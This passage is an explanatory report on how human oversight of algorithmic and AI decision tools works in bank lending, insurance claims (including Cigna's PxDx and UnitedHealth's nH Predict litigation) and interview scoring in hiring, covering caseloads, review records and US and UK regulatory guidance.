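When a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, two groups of people check the results. Credit officers read the model's recommendation and decide individual cases. Model owners, validators and auditors examine the model across thousands of cases, usually without seeing any applicant. US regulators have published guidance on the second group's work since 2011, and banks have spent heavily on following it, but it covers credit officers only briefly.

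The applicant is most at risk from a wrong refusal but, unlike the insulin user, has no part in the oversight and may never find out that the model made a mistake.

### An illustrative form

Gaube and colleagues published no form for finance, so the example below is for an invented bank. It builds on the credit lending entry in Fabric, a public repository of AI deployments, where Jorgensen and colleagues describe a private lender whose model uses the loan application, the lender's own customer data and external credit reports. The model recommends approval or refusal and gives feature-importance scores, which indicate how much each input influenced the recommendation. One or more credit officers, depending on the size of the loan, then make the final decision.

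The entry lists two risks: the model may repeat bias in past lending, and officers may rely on it too much in borderline cases. It leaves out the loan size at which a second officer joins and the number of applications each officer handles. All figures, thresholds and reporting lines in the illustration are invented.

| Task layer | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide who gets a loan. Risks: lending to people who can't repay, refusing people who could, and treating similar applicants differently. Outcomes: defaults, approval rates by group, successful appeals |
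| AI system | Statistical scoring model, version 4.2, in use since 1 March. Recommends approval or refusal. Known limitation: few self-employed people in the training data |
| Humans | Eight credit officers; applicants, who receive reasons for a refusal and can ask a different officer to look again |
| Organisation | Officers report to the head of lending, whose bonus depends partly on loan volume. 400 referred applications a day; 52 officer-hours for review |

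| Oversight layer | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Catch wrong recommendations before the bank acts on them | Find drift, bias and repeated errors | Check lending against fair lending, consumer and data protection law |
| Technology | Case screen with recommendation and feature-importance scores | Dashboard of defaults, approvals and overrides | Archive of decided cases; model inventory |
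| Personnel and authority | Credit officers: can reject a recommendation but can't stop the model | Model owner and validator: can require changes. Head of model risk: can suspend the model | Compliance officers: can reopen cases and halt a use. Internal audit: can inspect everything |
| Organisation | One officer for loans up to $50,000, two above; a senior officer decides if they disagree | Monthly committee; validator doesn't report to lending | Reports to the board's risk committee |
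| Monitor | Every referred application | Monthly, and after each model change | Quarterly sample of 200 files; complaints |
| Assess risk | Check the recommendation against income documents and the credit report | Investigate if defaults exceed the forecast by a fifth | Investigate unexplained differences between similar applicants |
| Decide | Officer's judgement; written reason for every rejection of a recommendation and a random tenth of agreements | Set thresholds; committee minutes | Legal standard; written opinion |
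| Intervene | Override, request documents or refer upwards | Adjust, retrain or suspend the model | Reopen cases, compensate applicants or halt a use |

The version, the caseload, the bonus, the right to a second look and the rule for disagreements fill gaps in the Dagstuhl template.

The feature-importance scores are of limited help to officers because they don't show whether the data behind a decision is accurate. If an applicant's credit report contained someone else's default, the scores would correctly indicate that a past default drove the refusal, but an officer would discover the mix-up only by reading the report and asking the applicant about it.

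### Is the review possible?

Eight officers who each have 6.5 hours a day for reviews have 52 hours in total. With 400 referred applications a day, they can spend an average of 7.8 minutes on each one (52 × 60 ÷ 400).

Even this figure is too high, because loans over $50,000 require a second officer. If 100 of the 400 loans exceed that amount, the officers have to complete 500 reviews, and the average falls to about 6.2 minutes per review. Unless the bank adds staff, the second reviews leave less time for the smaller loans.

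The bank can measure how long a proper review takes by timing officers while they check a sample of files carefully. If each review took 15 minutes, 500 reviews a day would take 125 hours and require nearly 20 officers. The bank could also let the model decide clear cases alone and refer fewer applications to officers. That may be reasonable, as long as the bank stops telling people that an officer reviews every application.

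The same check applies to the power to suspend the model. If each review took 20 minutes without the model, the officers could complete 156 of the 500 daily reviews, and the backlog would grow by 344 a day. The head of model risk would have the authority to suspend the model but a strong reason not to do so, unless the bank had planned for extra staff, a return to an earlier version of the model or a pause in lending.

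A one-minute note on every review would use more than eight of the 52 hours, so the illustrative bank asks for reasons on only a tenth of agreements. The case system should log the start and end of each review automatically, because an average of six minutes could include many approvals that took 20 seconds.

### What banks already document

Banks call the danger of relying on a faulty or misused model "model risk", and the work of controlling it "model risk management". The US framework for this work dates from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps most of the main concepts.

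The **model inventory** lists the models a bank is developing or using. Under SR 26-2, an effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand the risks of each model and of all its models together. For example, several models may fail at once because they share the same faulty data.

**Validation** tests whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limitations. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and review evidence from its continuing use. For a credit model, they compare the number of defaults it predicted with the number that occurred. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls such as limits on use.

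**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. A model fitted to borrower data from years of low unemployment may underestimate defaults in a recession.

**Effective challenge** means critical review of a model by experts who can get it changed. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Influence came from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from senior management. SR 26-2 instead lists expertise, independence and organisational standing. Both versions resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, and both are stricter than a rule that someone must review the model.

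**Roles** should be clear. Banks should name who is responsible for development, validation and monitoring, and consider conflicts of interest. Internal audit generally checks whether this whole arrangement is rigorous and effective, without repeating the validators' work.

The same principles apply to vendor models, even though the vendor may withhold code, data or methods. The bank depends on its supplier, as the radiology department does, but it should still learn how the model works, monitor its results and document any changes it makes to the model for its own business.

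### Why the officer is harder to see

These records mostly cover systemic oversight, with some compliance oversight through internal audit. They are much less useful for finding out what happened to a particular application.

| Record | Kind of oversight | Use in checking one loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Systemic and compliance | Can identify the model behind the recommendation |
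| Validation report | Systemic | Lists weaknesses the officer should have known about |
| Record of effective challenge | Systemic | Shows whether experts had already objected to the model |
| Monitoring reports | Systemic | May show that the model was deteriorating at the time |
| Statement of roles | Systemic and compliance | Identifies the model's reviewers, not the officer on the case |
| Vendor file | Systemic | May explain a local change to the model |
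| Credit file, kept separately | Real-time | May show who decided and why |

The credit file isn't part of model risk management, so its quality depends on other rules and on the bank's own practices. US law requires lenders to give a refused applicant specific reasons. Those reasons explain the outcome but don't show how carefully an officer examined the case.

The purpose of the guidance partly explains this. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as potential adverse financial consequences associated with models. A bank that wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant loses a little profit, while the applicant may lose a house purchase or a business. A bank could therefore manage model risk well by this definition and still have weak records of how it treats individuals.

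SR 11-7's analysis of model users fits credit officers well. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users may challenge a model weakly if changing it would hurt their business line, and that they are less likely to question results that benefit them. An officer with a lending target has much more reason to dispute a mistaken refusal than a mistaken approval. The agencies therefore advised banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line as well. That advice is sensible for the model itself, but officers still decide individual applications without an independent critic beside them, even when they are short of time.

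### The change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The same day, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examiner guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance; banks "should" align their policies with it | Guidance; non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |
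| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets, under the earlier threshold | Banks with more than $30 billion |
| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Analysis of overrides | Detailed discussion | No detailed discussion |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

Under the new guidance, supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. It still covers conventional credit-scoring models and other AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

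The two documentation passages differ sharply in tone. The old one, as quoted in a Society of Actuaries article, begins, "Without adequate documentation, model risk assessment and management will be ineffective." The new one begins, "Adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management." Its only other sentence gives examples such as keeping operations going, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and managing repairs to a model.

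SR 11-7 also called for records of a model's design, data, testing and judgemental adjustments. SR 26-2 mentions documenting the design during validation and documenting changes to vendor models. But SR 11-7 treated missing documentation as a failure of risk management, while SR 26-2 treats good documentation as helpful.

The loss of detail on overrides matters more for credit officers. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, lists override analysis among the topics that the new guidance no longer discusses in detail. Studying overrides is one of the few ways that model reviewers also learn about the model's users. A bank can keep analyzing overrides, but an examiner now has less text to cite if the bank stops.

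The case for the change is reasonable. According to Orrick, industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. Its detailed expectations led to heavy spending on fixed validation cycles and organisational structures. A small bank gains little from revalidating an unimportant forecasting tool every year. Under SR 26-2, a bank can monitor a minor model lightly and move its best validators to the model it uses for mortgage decisions.

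The main objection to the new guidance is that the agencies removed the old framework from generative and agentic AI without supplying another. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, makes this objection, though it accepts that a framework for conventional statistical models fitted language models badly. It also notes that the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges an AI agent, and the bank will have to guess what answer they expect.

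Flexibility is easier to defend for validation schedules than for records. An examiner can use a bank's written reasons to judge whether it was sensible to validate a low-risk model every three years instead of every year. The examiner has much less evidence if the bank doesn't record who challenged the model, what they found and what changed. The agencies could have relaxed the schedules and kept a short list of required records.

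### Guidance since April

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), so examiners could use this material at many lenders below the $30 billion mark.

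The most important addition is a framework that the OCC issued for its examiners on 4 November. It uses the term "super intelligence", the US government's new name for all AI. The OCC (2026) designed the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, including those used in credit decisions, and left conventional models under the April guidance. The framework's sixteen components include human control, accountability, documentation and independent challenge.

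Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two forms of human control in the framework. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice between them may depend on the possible consequences, how easily the bank can reverse an action, and the volume of work. In the illustrative bank, the credit officers are in the loop and the model risk team is on the loop.

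"Practical ability" and volume are welcome additions because they prompt an examiner to check the caseload. An examiner who asks how many applications the officers handle, and how many hours they have, will soon work out the 6.2-minute figure. The framework also covers a full inventory, accountable executives, an owner for each use, and written conditions for human review or suspension.

The framework guides examiners and creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. It lists many things a bank "may" document. In a footnote, the OCC discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it. This shows the weakness of a bare statement about human review, because a reader can't tell who the human was, how long they spent or what they changed.

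Commentators disagree about whether supervisors need more than this. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools they can use. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies that excluded agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. This request matters because even a good list of questions achieves little if examiners can't press a bank that answers them badly.

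### Accountability at the top

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, takes a more detailed approach to model records. Under its *Model risk management principles for banks*, banks sort models into tiers by importance and complexity and record the tiers in the model inventory. An independent reviewer should reassess each model's tier during validation, which makes it harder for a lending department to avoid scrutiny by labelling its own credit model minor. SR 26-2 leaves each bank to manage that risk itself.

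The UK principles also call for banks to document the owners, developers and users of every model. Listing the users would cover credit officers as a group, but it would not show which officer decided a given case or how carefully.

UK banks must also give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If a bank's credit model treated applicants badly, a supervisor could start with a named executive instead of a committee.

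Some officials now put more weight on this kind of responsibility than on human review of outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, doubted the value of a human in the loop and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

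The example of the bank supports these doubts. The credit officers control neither the number of applications nor the staffing, so blaming one of them for a rushed decision would not fix the cause. An executive who answers for the results can hire more officers, refer fewer cases to them or replace the model.

However, an accountable executive can't spot that a default on a particular applicant's credit report belongs to someone else. Somebody has to read the file, or the bank needs another way to catch the error. The officials' argument supports recording who is responsible for the staffing and results of human review, but it doesn't justify no longer recording the review itself.

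### Earnest and the missing overrides

A Massachusetts settlement offers an example of what enforceable records might look like. Earnest, a student loan company, uses algorithmic models to approve and price loans. Under the settlement, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced on 10 July 2025, Earnest would pay $2.5 million and change its practices (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest admitted no violation and denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

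The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the full terms. Several of the allegations concern the staff who used the models. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. But the state alleged that, in practice, underwriters could override the models on both approval and price until 2018. Earnest allegedly had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice of recording them.

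Anyone who read only Earnest's policy would have concluded that senior staff controlled every override. But according to the state, underwriters could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate earlier lending decisions. If so, undocumented human judgement still influenced lending after the company automated more of its work.

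Even the reasons Earnest gave for refusing applicants were allegedly unreliable. Staff chose them from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the real reasons, so they sometimes picked a different one. When a later system failed to generate a reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without any insight into the model. If so, a complete set of refusal letters would have been a misleading record of how Earnest made its decisions.

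The settlement requires Earnest to:

- set up an algorithmic oversight team with a chairperson responsible for its work
- let staff report concerns about bias to that team without repercussions
- keep an inventory of underwriting models, including their training data, parameters, dates of use and fair lending test results
- test its underwriting models for fair lending every year, and after events such as a model update
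- document all decisions by models and by human underwriters, and keep those records for four years
- keep data on each application, including the model's prediction, how the company used it, the outcome and any later default.

Earnest must also review its own compliance, correct any faults, report to the Attorney General's Office, and then submit annual reports for three years. The office can ask for raw data. Unlike SR 26-2, these duties are binding, and they cover the individual decisions that model risk records tend to miss.

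The settlement also covers "knockout rules", which reject applicants automatically if they fail a set condition. Until June 2023, one such rule excluded people without at least a green card. SR 26-2 leaves simple rule-based processes out of its definition of a model, so a bank that followed it literally might omit a rule like this from its inventory.

Some of the terms are weaker than they look. Earnest's governance programme must reflect "applicable guidance and best practices", but guidance can change, and the federal banking agencies changed theirs nine months later. The terms don't cap caseloads, or require Earnest to log how long each review takes or test whether underwriters notice a model's mistakes. The reports go to the Attorney General's Office, which must keep confidential information private, so applicants and researchers may never see them.

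Still, auditors could use the application data to check whether underwriters were right to overrule a model, which most oversight records don't allow. They could compare the default rate on loans that underwriters approved against the model's advice with the rate on similar loans that both the underwriter and the model favored. Refusals are harder to check because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. To learn how often its officers wrongly refuse people, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally turn down, or find out whether refused applicants later repaid other lenders.

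## Insurance: claims denied with little or no human review

The credit officers in the banking example had about six minutes for each application. Insurers deny some claims after far less human review, and others after none. A car insurer in the Fabric repository lets its AI system deny certain claims outright. Large US health insurers say a doctor decides every denial made on medical grounds, but journalists and plaintiffs dispute how much the doctor decides.

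### A car insurance claim, branch by branch

Jorgensen and colleagues describe a private insurer whose AI system summarises and reviews car insurance claims. The insurer wants to raise productivity and profit by giving its analysts fewer simple claims to read. The claims below are invented, but the routes they follow come from the Fabric entry.

| Claim | Route | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Three-car collision with injuries | Complex, so it bypasses the AI system | Claims analyst |
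| Cracked windscreen that fits no pattern the system knows | Simple, but the system is unsure and passes it on for validation | Claims analyst |
| Dented door, possibly damaged before the policy began | The system leans towards denial with low confidence and sends a report | Claims analyst |
| Scraped bumper, apparently a week after the policy ended | The system is highly confident in denial | AI system |

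Suppose the driver with the scraped bumper had renewed her policy, but the insurer recorded the payment late. The system would deny her claim with high confidence, and no employee would look at it unless the insurer's data checks caught the mistake. She could appeal, but only after the denial.

The system can deny a claim by itself, but an analyst must approve any payment. This is an odd way to divide the work, because the required review protects the insurer from wrong payments but doesn't protect customers from wrong denials.

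The number of wrong automatic denials depends on the confidence threshold above which the system may deny a claim without human review. Suppose that each month the system scores 1,000 claims at 95% confidence or more, averaging 98%, and another 1,000 between 90% and 95%, averaging 92%. If the scores are accurate, 20 denials in the first group are wrong and 80 in the second. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% would double the number of automatic denials and raise the number of wrong ones from 20 to 100. At ten minutes per claim, it would also save the analysts 167 hours a month. If the system is overconfident, which the entry lists as the main risk, there would be even more errors.

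Whoever sets the threshold decides which customers get a human reviewer. That is an oversight decision, and it needs an owner whose targets don't become easier to meet when the threshold falls. The record should include the current value, who approved it and when, the test results behind it, the model version, and how many claims the system denied at each setting.

The Fabric entry has none of this. Jorgensen and colleagues call the threshold an organisational "best practice" in one place and an organisational "policy" in another. They define a policy as mandatory, so a reader can't tell whether a team could change the threshold on its own. The researchers also could not verify what practitioners told them.

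Appeals reveal only the errors that customers contest, so they are a weak substitute for checking the threshold for automatic denials. To estimate how many errors go uncontested, analysts could recheck a random sample of those denials.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". PxDx compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis code that the patient's doctor submitted. If the pair is on Cigna's list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director signs the denial.

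In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 cases took ten seconds.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of review. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 78 doctors working full time for two months.

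Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers, and nobody outside the company seems to have audited them. The total of 300,000 denials in two months is plausible given Cigna's own figures. The company says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. If the other 6% were all denied, 300,000 denials would imply five million PxDx claims in those two months and at least 30 million claims overall, an annual rate of roughly ten for each of the 18 million people in Cigna's plans. The 1.2-second average is harder to check without knowing how Cigna measured it, though the former doctor's account implies an even faster pace.

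PxDx used simple rules to look up pairs of codes on a list. It learned nothing from data, so it wasn't AI in the usual sense. The lookup was a very basic algorithm, although Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Fabric would count it as AI, since Jorgensen and colleagues include rule-based systems. The label makes little difference to oversight, because a doctor who never opens the file can't catch a mistake by either kind of system.

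### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the company says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and doesn't stop anyone getting care because Cigna applies it only after treatment. It says doctors can appeal or resubmit a claim with an updated code, and those in its network shouldn't bill the patient for a denied service. Cigna also says that medical directors review claims with mismatched codes and have no incentive to deny them.

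This defence is partly sound. If a plan covers a chemical peel only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, a doctor may have little to add. But codes don't capture everything in a patient's medical record. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

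The economics also make it hard to believe that Cigna intended a full review. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial normally can cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A proper review would have cost more than that. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that claims on the list were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

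Two class actions over PxDx are under way. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge in the California case ruled in spring 2025 that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty could proceed, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they were still gathering evidence.

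### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns a prediction rather than a list of codes. After a hospital stay, older patients may need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will stay in the facility by comparing them with past patients.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage under its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the US public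 insurance programme for older people.

UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. These doctors train for eight to twelve weeks and, according to the company, do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help schedule reviews, though they set the final dates.

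Even on this account, the tool could affect denials. Coverage can end only after a review, so by helping to set the review date, the tool also influences when coverage might end. Whether that harms patients depends on how freely coordinators depart from the prediction. Potter, citing earlier reporting on internal naviHealth documents, says that the company set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, it would leave more room for judgement, but it would still reward staff for following the tool's predictions.

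The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes it from the complaint, along with the allegation that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it isn't an error rate for the tool. If 0.2% of 10,000 denials were appealed, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

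### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The lawsuit now centres on that promise, and the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review it described.

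The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, determines which internal records the plaintiffs can see. UnitedHealth must produce:

- policies and training materials for nursing facility claims since 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care
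- records of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the names of its members
- projected savings on post-acute care, and records of government investigations
- the names of the staff involved in ending coverage for a sample of 300 patients.

UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The court chose well for a question about oversight, because the evaluations and pay records can show whether staff felt free to disagree with a prediction, whereas source code would help explain it. UnitedHealth had argued that the AI Review Board's records were irrelevant.

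UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to produce the documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (2026) reports that the deadline was extended and that the company had begun producing documents in stages. These go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public will see only what the parties later file openly in court.

As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. The plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask for certification. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) ends fact discovery in March 2027 and requires the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027.

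### Two versions of the same form

Cigna and UnitedHealth could both fill in the Dagstuhl template with reassuring answers. The table shows each insurer's account next to that of its critics. The evidence on Cigna comes from internal documents and former employees, while much of the case against UnitedHealth is still only alleged.

| Field | As the insurer describes it | As reporting or plaintiffs describe it |
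|---|---|---|
| Cigna: personnel | Medical directors, who are qualified doctors | The same doctors, some signing tens of thousands of denials a month |
| Cigna: authority | Review mismatched claims and discuss them with the treating doctor | Sign batches without the information needed to reject a denial |
| Cigna: monitoring | Review of each claim whose codes don't match | No patient file opened; monthly scorecards count cases handled |
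| UnitedHealth: personnel | 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors | The same staff, with nH Predict making the real decision |
| UnitedHealth: authority | Only medical directors can deny care, using Medicare criteria | Formal authority, but pressure on staff to follow the prediction |
| UnitedHealth: monitoring | Periodic review of clinical documents | Tracking of stays against the predicted length |

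The personnel entries hardly differ, so a list of qualified reviewers is poor evidence of effective oversight. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Cigna's doctors may have had causal power, since their signatures completed the denials, but they lacked epistemic access.

**Time per case** would show the difference at Cigna most quickly. The claims software could record when a doctor opened a file, which documents they viewed and when they signed. As with the credit officers, an auditor would need the individual times as well as the average. Batch sizes and denials per doctor per day would also help. A long review doesn't prove that the doctor was careful, since a file can sit open unread, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record.

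Appeal reversal rates are useful only alongside the share of people who appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial, so on 300,000 denials it would expect about 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 denials would get no second review. According to Potter, all Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Insurers or outside reviewers therefore overturned close to a tenth of all denials. Only a review of a random sample of the unappealed denials would show how many of those were wrong.

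For nH Predict, time per case might be a poor measure of human review, because a medical director could spend 20 minutes on a file and still defer to the prediction. A better entry would be the gap between the predicted length of each stay and the day coverage ended. If the two match far more often than the patients' clinical records can explain, the tool is probably driving the decisions. The staff targets belong beside that entry. The court also noted that a 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase warrants scrutiny, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and its tool at the same time, so the increase alone can't show which caused it.

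### What the rules require

The rules on medical review don't apply to the car insurer. The Fabric entry refers only to "consumer protection practices", and the EU AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include car insurance claims, so the threshold record would probably depend on the insurer's own policy.

Many US states already required a doctor to review medical denials when ProPublica published its investigation. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with the state's law, which requires them to be objective and flexible.

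Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by calling its system simple code matching. Insurers must describe the use and oversight of these tools in their written policies, review the tools' performance periodically and open them to state inspection. The law doesn't require insurers to record how long a doctor spent on a denial or whether the doctor opened the file.

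Under Medicare's February 2024 guidance, an insurer may use an algorithm like nH Predict to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it can't end coverage on the prediction alone. The insurer must assess the individual patient, and a doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review a medical denial before the insurer issues it.

Patients see little of that review. According to UnitedHealth Group's February memorandum, Medicare requires nursing facilities to notify patients when their coverage is ending, but patients get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. If the plaintiffs are right that about 0.2% of patients appeal, about 998 in every 1,000 never receive that explanation.

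## Hiring: several overseers for one scoring system

A rejected job applicant usually learns the outcome but not how the employer reached it. If the employer used a scoring tool, she can't tell whether a manager watched her recorded interview or relied only on a low score. The hiring form by Gaube and colleagues covers such a tool and assigns a hiring manager, a technician and compliance officers to oversee it. More overseers should make mistakes easier to catch, but only if each knows which mistakes are theirs to fix.

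### From a poor microphone to a low score

A transcription module turns each applicant's recorded answers into text. An evaluation module then scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The developers trained this module on 1,000 earlier applicants and their answers. The manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview.

Suppose an applicant says "I led audits of our suppliers" into a cheap microphone, and the transcript reads "I let orders of our supplies". Her score then depends partly on a sentence she never said. According to the form, poor audio makes transcripts less accurate, and the effect is worse for applicants whose first language isn't English. Two equally able applicants with the same microphone can therefore get different scores because only one of them grew up speaking English.

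The manager has a warning tool that monitors audio quality and the word error rate, roughly the share of words a transcript gets wrong. Calculating this rate requires a correct transcript for comparison, and nobody has one for a new interview. The tool would have to estimate the rate, perhaps from the transcription module's confidence scores. If the module gives a high score to a wrong transcript of an unfamiliar accent, the manager may get no warning. The form lists no failure modes for the warning tool, so a reader wouldn't know to ask about this.

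### What a single score can't show

Even an attentive manager could miss the problem, because she sees one applicant at a time. In a hypothetical example, 200 native English speakers score 65 on average, while 200 equally able non-native speakers average 60 because transcription errors lower their scores by five points. Both groups have a standard deviation of 12 points. A score of 61 that should have been 66 wouldn't surprise the manager, since plenty of native speakers also score 61.

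The technician could see the problem by comparing the two averages. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points (12 × √(2/200)), so a five-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also affects invitations more than it might seem. If the manager invites everyone who scores at least 70, and scores follow a normal curve, she will invite about 34% of the native speakers and 20% of the others.

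The technician can make this comparison only if the employer knows each applicant's first language, and the form doesn't explain where that information would come from. The comparison also can't show what causes a gap. To test whether transcription causes it, the technician could have people correct a sample of transcripts by hand and then run the evaluation module again. If the non-native speakers' scores rose by about five points, transcription would clearly be the cause.

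The form lists time-to-hire and the later job performance of the people hired as the outcomes for the hiring task. Neither would reveal this harm. Wrongly rejected applicants never join the company, so it can't measure their performance.

### How two overseers can leave a problem to each other

When Gaube and colleagues filled in the form, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other (diffusion of responsibility). They don't say which two, but the manager and the technician are the most likely pair.

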